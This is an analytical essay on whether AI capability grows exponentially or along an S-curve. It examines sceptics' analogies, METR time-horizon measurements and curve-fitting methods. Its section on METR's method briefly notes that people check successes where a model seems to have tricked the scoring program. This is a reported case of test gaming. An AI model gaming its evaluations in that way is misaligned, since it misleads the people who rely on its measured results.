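Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. But he argues that people who claim AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong, or explain why they don't start from the Lindy rule.

One reply is that a forecaster who extends an exponential without saying where it stops has also left out something everyone knows will happen. Another is that ignorance doesn't justify a precise number. *Against the Copernicans*, a philosopher's 2007 post on Crooked Timber, criticizes attempts to derive exact probabilities from so little data, and the spread of results from different starting dates supports this criticism. A range, such as 12% to 54%, would be more honest than 22%.

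Even on Alexander's own terms, the burden of proof depends on how much longer the trend has to last. If the trend began in 2019, it has a 78% chance of lasting at least two more years, a 50% chance of lasting seven and a 26% chance of lasting twenty. A forecaster whose prediction about AI requires two more years of the same growth can reasonably ask sceptics for evidence of an earlier slowdown, but one whose prediction requires twenty has to provide evidence that the growth will last.

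## Which comparisons between AI and other growing systems are sound?

Much of sceptics' evidence for an early slowdown in AI comes from comparisons with other systems, such as science, animal populations and aircraft. A comparison supports a forecast if whatever slowed the other system also acts on AI, and if we can estimate when it will do so. The best-known comparisons point to real obstacles to growth, but they give little reason to expect those obstacles to stop AI at any particular level.

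### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The singularity is the point after which ever smarter machines would make the future unpredictable, and Kurzweil expected it by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

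Their reason was what they called the complexity brake. In the extracts that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in understanding the brain would therefore slow down. This resembles the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues later measured in many fields.

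The weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument was the premise that human-level software requires a deep understanding of cognition. AI companies instead train large neural networks on data, and they do so without that understanding. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters still don't know what intelligence is or why larger models keep getting better. Yet *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts how, in November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) had objected that engineers could do without the understanding. Cannon was right about that, although he expected them to scan and simulate brains. Allen and Greaves's forecast hasn't failed, since its date is still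 19 years away, but the brake they described applies to an approach that AI researchers didn't take.

### Does self-improvement give only linear progress?

François Chollet, creator of the neural-network software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. He wrote that civilisation already improves itself, because science produces tools and knowledge that help scientists. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his conclusion that this loop has produced only "measurably linear progress" in solving problems. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says this is partly because no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Amdahl's law describes the same effect in computing.

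Chollet had earlier built a small model of scientific progress in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). It contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Each researcher in turn spends 100 units of effort on whichever remaining discoveries add up to the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so even exponentially growing resources give only linear progress.

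Chollet's figures don't support an exponential fall in impact, which would have left the third researcher with about 120 points. Because researchers first do the work that has the most impact for the effort, total impact in this model rises roughly with the square root of total effort. That rule gives the three researchers 816, 338 and 259 points, close to what Chollet found. If total effort doubles every ten years, total impact doubles every twenty. Impact therefore grows exponentially, at half the rate of effort, until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the impact available.

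The square-root rule does give linear progress in one important case, when an AI does the research on fixed hardware and its speed is proportional to what it has already discovered. Its discoveries grow exponentially only if the hardware does too. Chollet himself allowed for exponential progress early on, and for better than linear progress if resources grow fast enough.

Whether progress is linear also depends on how it is measured. Chollet judged science by the significance of its discoveries, and thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Crivello replied by citing income per person, which has grown exponentially. Neither measure shows how fast problem-solving ability has grown.

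AI's recent test scores don't fit a prediction of steady linear progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared linear and accelerating trends on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Williams also cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. But one acceleration doesn't show that growth will stay exponential, and Chollet's bottlenecks may still appear.

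### Modis and the universal S-curve

The physicist Theodore Modis has made the most sustained attempt to forecast with S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that a chain of them lies within a larger S-curve that also levels off. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

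Unlike most sceptics, Modis estimates how much growth remains. He argues that a process at less than 10% of its ceiling can't seriously affect society, just as a seedling is too small to matter in a forest. A trend that already matters therefore has limited room to grow, and his examples put its ceiling at 7 to 14 times its present level. If this were true of AI, we could use its present impact to set an upper limit on its future growth.

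Computer chips are a counterexample. The IBM PC of 1981 was already changing office work with a processor of 29,000 transistors, and some chips now have about three million times as many. Modis's own work also shows how much a fitted ceiling depends on the data. His S-curve for world population since 1900 levels off at around 9 billion. When he fitted one to the past 2,000 years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, though he stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

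His forecasts have a mixed record.

| Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths in the 1990s | It did, by about 1995 |
| US internet use would level off at 72% of the population | It reached about 92% |
| Transistors per chip would rise less than eightfold after 2012 | They rose about thirtyfold |
| The next great milestone in history would come around 2033 | Modis now dates it to 2023 |

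The AIDS forecast, made from data up to 1988, was successful. By then AIDS caused roughly 1% of US deaths, which was already more than a third of the curve's ceiling. The internet forecast failed even though the share of people online can't exceed 100%.

In the most ambitious part of his case, Modis treats the great turning points of history, or milestones, as equally important. He measures the change each brought by dividing its importance by the number of years until the next. In 2012, an S-curve fitted to these values predicted the next milestone in 2033, while an exponential predicted one in 2009 and four more by 2021. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he still expected the next milestone in 2033 and suggested that AI might be part of it. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts AI as a milestone of 2023, says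 change may be at its peak, and expects the next milestone around 2050.

So the S-curve's forecast was ten years too late, while the exponential's was 14 years too early and included four further milestones that never came. But the peak comes from the shape of the curve Modis chose to fit and does not appear in the data. The last four gaps between his milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. Modis also raises a more basic doubt, that milestones may only seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better.

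### A list of constraints

Other sceptics argue from AI's inputs rather than from past growth curves. Around 2023, some argued that progress depends on computing power, algorithms, data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world, and that a limit on any one of these would be enough to end exponential growth. Moore's law was slowing, and AI companies had already used much of the text that people have written. These sceptics concluded that AI would level off fairly soon, at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knew everything humanity knows.

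One binding constraint is enough to stop growth, as Liebig's rule implies, but a list of constraints doesn't show when any of them will bind. Companies made up for slower progress in chips by buying more chips. The argument also included an exception for games such as Go, where a program can generate its own experience by playing against itself. Mathematics turned out to be similar, because software can check whether a proof is correct. An AI can therefore learn from its own attempts, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in anything people had written.

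The points about experiments and predictability have held up better. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, no matter how clever its designer is. In chaotic systems, exponentially better measurements extend forecasts only linearly. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about a week. This limits what an AI can achieve in such systems, but not how well it can write software or do mathematics.

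### A test for comparisons

Four questions help readers judge whether a comparison with AI is sound. What stock is growing? What does it consume? What balancing feedback slows its growth? Does growth stop because of a natural limit or because people stop paying? The table lists the answers for three familiar systems and for AI.

| System | Growing stock | What it consumes | Balancing feedback | What sets the limit |
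|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a flask | cells | glucose | less glucose remains for each cell | nature, given the amount in the flask |
| Epidemic | infected people | people who aren't yet immune | each case meets fewer of them | mostly nature, sometimes caution |
| Aircraft speed record | engines and design knowledge | development money | each gain costs more and is worth less | largely willingness to pay |
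| AI capability | chips, software and trained models | money, electricity, data and research effort | higher costs and harder discoveries | not yet known |

Bacteria and epidemics are the standard examples of S-curves, but they are poor guides to AI. Both use up a fixed supply that someone could measure in advance, and their growth doesn't add to it. Bacteria, for example, can't make more glucose. But AI companies can spend their revenue on chips and power stations, and AI can help design better chips and algorithms. AI's supplies are still finite, but we can't work out its limit from the amount available today.

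### The aircraft speed record

Aircraft are a better comparison, because engineers replaced each generation of engines as it approached its limits. The first official speed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. By 1939 propeller aircraft had reached 755 km/h, but propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Jets took the record in 1945. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised it by 38%, to 1,822 km/h. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year before that flight, and by 208 km/h a year from then until 1965.

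In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set a speed record of 3,530 km/h that has stood for 50 years. At top speed its engines worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's motion to compress the incoming air. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of engines up to that point, and attributes the halt since then both to the limits of the last generation and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop another.

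Physics did make further progress difficult. The power needed to overcome drag rises with roughly the cube of speed, so doubling the speed at a given altitude takes about eight times the power. At the Blackbird's speed, the air heats an aircraft's skin enough to weaken aluminium, so Lockheed built the plane mostly from titanium. But faster flight was possible. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and in 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft reached nearly 11,000 km/h. Neither holds the record, because another aircraft carried each into the air.

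Further increases in speed also became less useful. At 900 km/h, a flight of 5,400 km takes six hours. Doubling the speed saves three hours, and doubling it again saves another hour and a half. The military had less need for fast reconnaissance aircraft once satellites could take the photographs, and the US Air Force retired the Blackbird for good in 1998.

The airspeed record is an imperfect example of a flattening exponential because it never grew at a steady percentage rate. It rose nearly fivefold between 1906 and 1913, then took until 1945 to rise nearly fivefold again. A long halt also doesn't prove that a technology has reached its ceiling. AI Impacts found that the highest temperature at which a material superconducts stayed level for 27 years after 1988, then rose again.

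Growth in AI, like growth in aircraft speed, can stop because nobody will pay for the next step. Modis made a similar argument in 2012, when he predicted that demand for computing power would fade as demand for faster cars had. The comparison holds only if improving AI also becomes less valuable. Each doubling of an aircraft's speed saves half as much time as the one before, but a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth more than twice as much if it can then do a whole job instead of parts of it.

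### How high might the ceiling be?

Aircraft speed followed an S-curve and levelled off at about 30 times the speed of the fastest birds in level flight. Someone who correctly predicted that curve in 1906 would still have been wrong to conclude that aircraft would never fly faster than birds. AI progress could likewise level off far above human ability.

The argument for a high ceiling starts from the limits on the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and evolved for survival and reproduction rather than mathematics. Machines don't share these constraints. Fisher and Severini, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, write that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Crivello adds that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about a megawatt, as much as 50,000 brains, and that engineers can copy a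 successful program as often as their hardware allows.

This argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling near human level, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. How high it is depends on the task. Chess programs have kept improving far beyond the best human players, but a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. Real work lies between the two, and nobody knows how much room most of it leaves for improvement.

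Difficulty could also limit how far AI can improve itself. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the effort of designing an intelligence rises with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next generation would improve by 19%, and no later AI would be more than twice as intelligent as the first. This ceiling depends on every generation having the same amount of time and starting from scratch. If each generation had ten times as long, the ceiling would be ten times as high. If each built on the work of the last, intelligence would grow linearly without a ceiling, even under the same square law.

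Training data could set a lower ceiling. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who distinguishes tasks that are easy for AI from hard ones. Hard tasks have no clear measure of success, so a model has to learn them by copying people, which Acemoglu argues won't produce better than human performance. Models can't simply generate their own examples either, because a model trained mostly on other models' output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

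Acemoglu's argument is persuasive for tasks on which only people can judge the result, although a model that copies the best of many people could still outperform most of them. The argument doesn't apply where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. AI's ceiling may therefore be much lower in management or design than in proving theorems.

### Choosing a reference class

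Comparing AI with a group of past cases avoids relying on one favourite example, but the result depends on which group is chosen. If the group is all cases of exponential growth, every case ends eventually, but nobody has counted how long they usually last. If the group is information technologies, which Kurzweil prefers, the best-known trends have doubled more than 20 times. That makes continued growth look likely, but people know about those trends because they lasted.

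The class shrinks further if it includes only trends that have grown as much as AI already has. Williams reports that AI's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, which together imply more than 15 doublings. Most of the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied halved far fewer times, so they are a poor guide to what happens after 15 doublings. The few trends that got that far are mostly in computing.

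Economists often put AI in a third class, general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, as Williams notes. One possible reason, which Fisher and Severini describe, is that slow innovation in one industry can hold back others that depend on it. Some people expect safety concerns to delay the use of AI, perhaps for decades, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. These base rates concern how quickly people adopt a technology, not how quickly it improves. AI models could continue to improve exponentially while most companies take twenty years to reorganise around them.

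One can also compare predictions instead of technologies. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence, starts from the fact that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This starting point is reasonable, but it has led good forecasters to underestimate AI capability. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will develop, not the direction.

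Forecasters can reduce the disagreement by choosing a separate reference class for each part of the question. Earlier general-purpose technologies are relevant to how soon AI will raise productivity, and costly projects such as particle accelerators are relevant to how long investors and governments will keep paying for larger models. AI's effect on AI research has no close precedent, because no earlier technology did much of the intellectual work needed to improve it.

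## Which measures of AI capability grow exponentially?

Of the usual measures of AI capability, only the time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Scores on individual tests flatten as they approach 100%, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, rises roughly in a straight line. The same models can show all three patterns because ability has no natural unit and each measure uses its own scale.

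### Ability has no natural unit

Chemists can describe acidity by the concentration of hydrogen ions or by pH, which falls by 1 each time the concentration rises tenfold. If the concentration in a flask doubles every hour, it grows exponentially while the pH falls linearly. This causes no confusion because both scales describe ions that can be counted, whereas ability has no comparable underlying quantity to count.

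Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. In Lewis's view, no measure of AI capability has this property. A constant percentage rate also requires a scale with a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so a 20°C day isn't twice as hot as a 10°C day.

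Lewis's objection applies to ability in general, but not to every quantity related to it. The length of a task in hours has equal units and a true zero, so a time horizon can double. But whether a model with double the horizon is twice as able has no answer until someone defines "twice as able".

### One set of models, three curves

Suppose that a company releases one model a year, each with four times the time horizon of the last. Suppose also that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If h is a model's time horizon and t is the length of a task, the odds are h/t, and

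chance of success = h/(h + t)

The table shows three ways to describe these models. The ability index is an arbitrary scale that adds 10 points each time the horizon quadruples.

| Year | Time horizon | Ability index | Success on 16-minute tasks | Success on 17-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 100 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 110 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 120 | 50% | 1.5% |
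| 3 | 64 minutes | 130 | 80% | 6% |
| 4 | 4.3 hours | 140 | 94% | 20% |
| 5 | 17 hours | 150 | 98% | 50% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the success rate on 16-minute tasks follows a logistic curve exactly. Although every model improves on the one before by the same factor, a test using only 16-minute tasks would show progress almost stopping after year 4, while one using 17-hour tasks would show it speeding up sharply at about the same time.

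Real scores have behaved similarly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%. While the best scores rose from 86% to about 90%, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5.

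People draw opposite conclusions from such scores. The management professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponential curves to four tests and wrote that AI was improving exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that all four tests stop at 100%. One test compares AI with human experts at professional work. Mollick's curve for it stood at 87% in early March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April. An exponential is indeed the wrong curve for a percentage, but the article also treats the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly, which doesn't follow. In the table, the score on 16-minute tasks flattens while the models keep improving as fast as before.

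The ECI avoids the 100% ceiling by using many tests of different difficulty. It relies on item-response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. On any given test, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If the ECI rises in a straight line, those odds therefore grow exponentially, so "linear" progress in the ECI is not slower than "exponential" progress in time horizons.

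Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that Epoch AI doesn't tie the ECI to any outside quantity. This lets the index combine many tests but makes it harder to interpret. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a rise from 100 to 150 doesn't mean that capability grew by 50%. Forecasters can still check whether scores are rising faster than before, as Epoch AI did by comparing linear and accelerating trends. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a similar index, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts one trend on its graph at 29 points a year.

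### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The suite METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging from a few seconds to about 30 hours. About four people typically attempted each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, but METR lacked usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure for those.

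METR then runs each AI model on every task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. People check any success where the model seems to have tricked the scoring program. The time the model takes doesn't count, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

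Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The number α is higher for more able models, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the time horizon h, p is one half and the left-hand side is zero, so

h = 2^(α/β)

If β stays constant and α rises by the same amount each year, h grows exponentially. The table above uses a β of about 0.69, which means the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

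A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's earlier estimate put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a model can't reach a thousand-hour horizon by solving a thousand one-hour problems.

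METR also warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day of an employee's work. The people it times start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks also have unusually clear instructions and criteria for success.

### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with 50% success. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long, and models did worse on messier tasks.

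When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but its estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of this change came from new estimates for existing models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR concluded that the trend probably differed slightly because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

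The best models could soon do most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Whereas scores on a percentage test bunch together near the top when the test becomes too easy, METR's estimate can be far too high because there are too few failures on long tasks to set an upper limit.

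Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It could also be hard to find anyone willing to take a month off for it.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks. At this doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimated rather than measured.

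In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But if the old and new tasks are comparable, the 24-hour prediction was close.

The November results also cover work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

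Ratings like these rank models but don't measure the distance between them. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", so it makes no sense to call this progress exponential or linear. There are too few judgment tasks to tell whether it is fast or slow. One reason to expect slower progress on such tasks is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success.

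### Do the horizons measure what they seem to?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a curve to the relation between length and difficulty instead of a straight line. A straight line was about right for most lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, by all 12 of their scoring methods.

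They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time. When they rescaled these estimates and raised 2 to the power of each one, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability in which the time marked on the axis doubles with each equal step up. The relation between the index and the horizon in the table thus also appears in real data.

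The labels could become misleading as METR adds longer tasks. If one-month tasks are barely harder for AI than one-week tasks, a small gain in ability would carry the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon would stall even if ability kept rising at its usual pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight relation to continue. So the trend could bend in either direction because of the tasks rather than the models.

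Errors in the human task times affect the estimated length of the time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating those task times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

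This pattern arises because errors in METR's task lengths change the doubling time only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks. If the people METR hired were all twice as fast as typical professionals, every task would be twice as long as METR thinks. Every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Horizons would then be doubling even faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

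METR's choices of method also affect how long the measured horizons are. A correction to its curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). The choice of tasks seems to affect the trend more than any of the errors in timing, since the January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models, then compared them with data on AI's performance inside each company. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an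 adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, were more than 110 times too long for both companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

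These figures support Naam's argument about the level of the horizon. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take around three hours, their 50% horizon is roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found for the best public models. This gap is narrower than the one at 80% success.

Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks are less discouraging. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which made the odds of success 2.9 times as high. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, the horizon also grew 2.9-fold, doubling every 4.6 months. That is closer to METR's 3.6 months than to stagnation, although two readings can't establish an exponential and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI.

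Naam records three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the best measure. This objection has some merit, because an estimate converted from one scale to another carries the errors of both. The benchmark figures are also less certain at 80% success. METR (2026) explains that it fits one simple curve to all of a model's results, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement.

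Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. If so, some forecasts about the best AI anywhere could still be right, but the ratios of 33 and 41 would not change, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark estimates. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The last reply is that some of the tasks are impossible, and it could matter a great deal. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to find a file that someone has deleted. If a share q of tasks is impossible at every length, the formula behind the table becomes

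chance of success = (1 − q) × h/(h + t)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of h if no tasks are impossible, an eighth if 10% are, and a sixteenth if 15% are. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for the model to succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling by only 30% when 15% of tasks are impossible. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap at 80% success, and for some of the difference between that gap and the one at 50%.

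Employers might reply that real work includes hopeless requests, and that a good employee would notice them. METR largely agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into hours of labour saved, but it is much weaker evidence that the horizon has stopped growing exponentially.

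### What corresponds to population?

The logistic equation suits a population because animals produce more animals and eat the food that limits them. A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't turn into one of 54 hours by itself, and it doesn't use anything up. Time horizons, test scores and ECI points are properties of the best available design, as top speed is for aircraft or fitness is for Lenski's bacteria. They have no carrying capacity in the ecologist's sense, so fitting an S-curve to them won't find one.

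The stock of computing power is the closest thing in AI to a population. People can count it from zero, and it grows when companies spend AI revenue on more chips. The comparison is loose because this feedback depends on customers and investors, who can stop paying. Research effort is another candidate. If AI does much of the research, its capability will affect its own growth, even though capability has no natural unit.

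The shape of the ability curve then depends on how much a larger stock of computing power raises ability. Suppose every doubling of computing power multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. While computing power grows exponentially, so does the horizon, and an index like the ECI rises in a straight line. If computing power began to grow by only a fixed amount each year, the horizon would follow a power law and the index would rise more and more slowly, even if AI were still far from any limit on intelligence.

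## Do the AI data fit an exponential or an S-curve?

AI time horizons up to November 2026 fit an exponential, or something slightly faster, better than they fit an S-curve that has already begun to flatten. The best-known S-curve fitted to them implied a ceiling of a few hours, and the best public models have since reached 27 hours. But no fit to past data can rule out an S-curve with a ceiling far above the present level.

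### An inflection point in June 2025

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. METR had found that such curves put the inflection point far in the future, but this one put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the work appeared in February 2026. This is the Wharton curve that Astral Codex Ten ranks first among premature S-curves. The work later became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

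A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling METR's figures from around that date gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve therefore levels off between three and four hours.

The same figures help explain why a slowdown seemed plausible. GPT-5, which OpenAI released 16 weeks after o3, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 49% longer than o3's. That rate is equivalent to doubling every six and a half months, which matches METR's average since 2019. But in the year before o3, horizons had doubled about every four months, so growth appeared to slow only if one looked at the last two years rather than the whole history.

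METR says it doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and early data alone barely constrain the curve's ceiling. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the method.

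### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues report an average squared difference from the data of 27.37 for their S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The unit must be squared minutes, because in squared hours the exponential would typically miss by 18 hours, far longer than any horizon in the data. The S-curve therefore typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18 minutes.

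This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that made this particular error as small as possible. METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The difference matters a great deal when the data range from seconds to hours. Suppose that three AI models have horizons of 1, 10 and 200 minutes, and that two curves give these values for them:

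| | Actual horizon | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 1 minute | 2 | 1 |
| Middle model | 10 minutes | 20 | 10 |
| Newest model | 200 minutes | 210 | 240 |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | | 201 | 1,600 |
| Sum of squared errors, in doublings | | 2.0 | 0.07 |

Curve A fits eight times better when error is measured in minutes, but curve B fits almost thirty times better when it is measured in doublings. An error of 20% on the newest model adds 1,600 to the total when error is measured in minutes, while an error of 100% on the oldest adds only 1. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. From 2019 until GPT-4 in 2023, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from a few seconds to about 4 minutes, so a curve that stayed at zero would never have been wrong by more than about 4 minutes.

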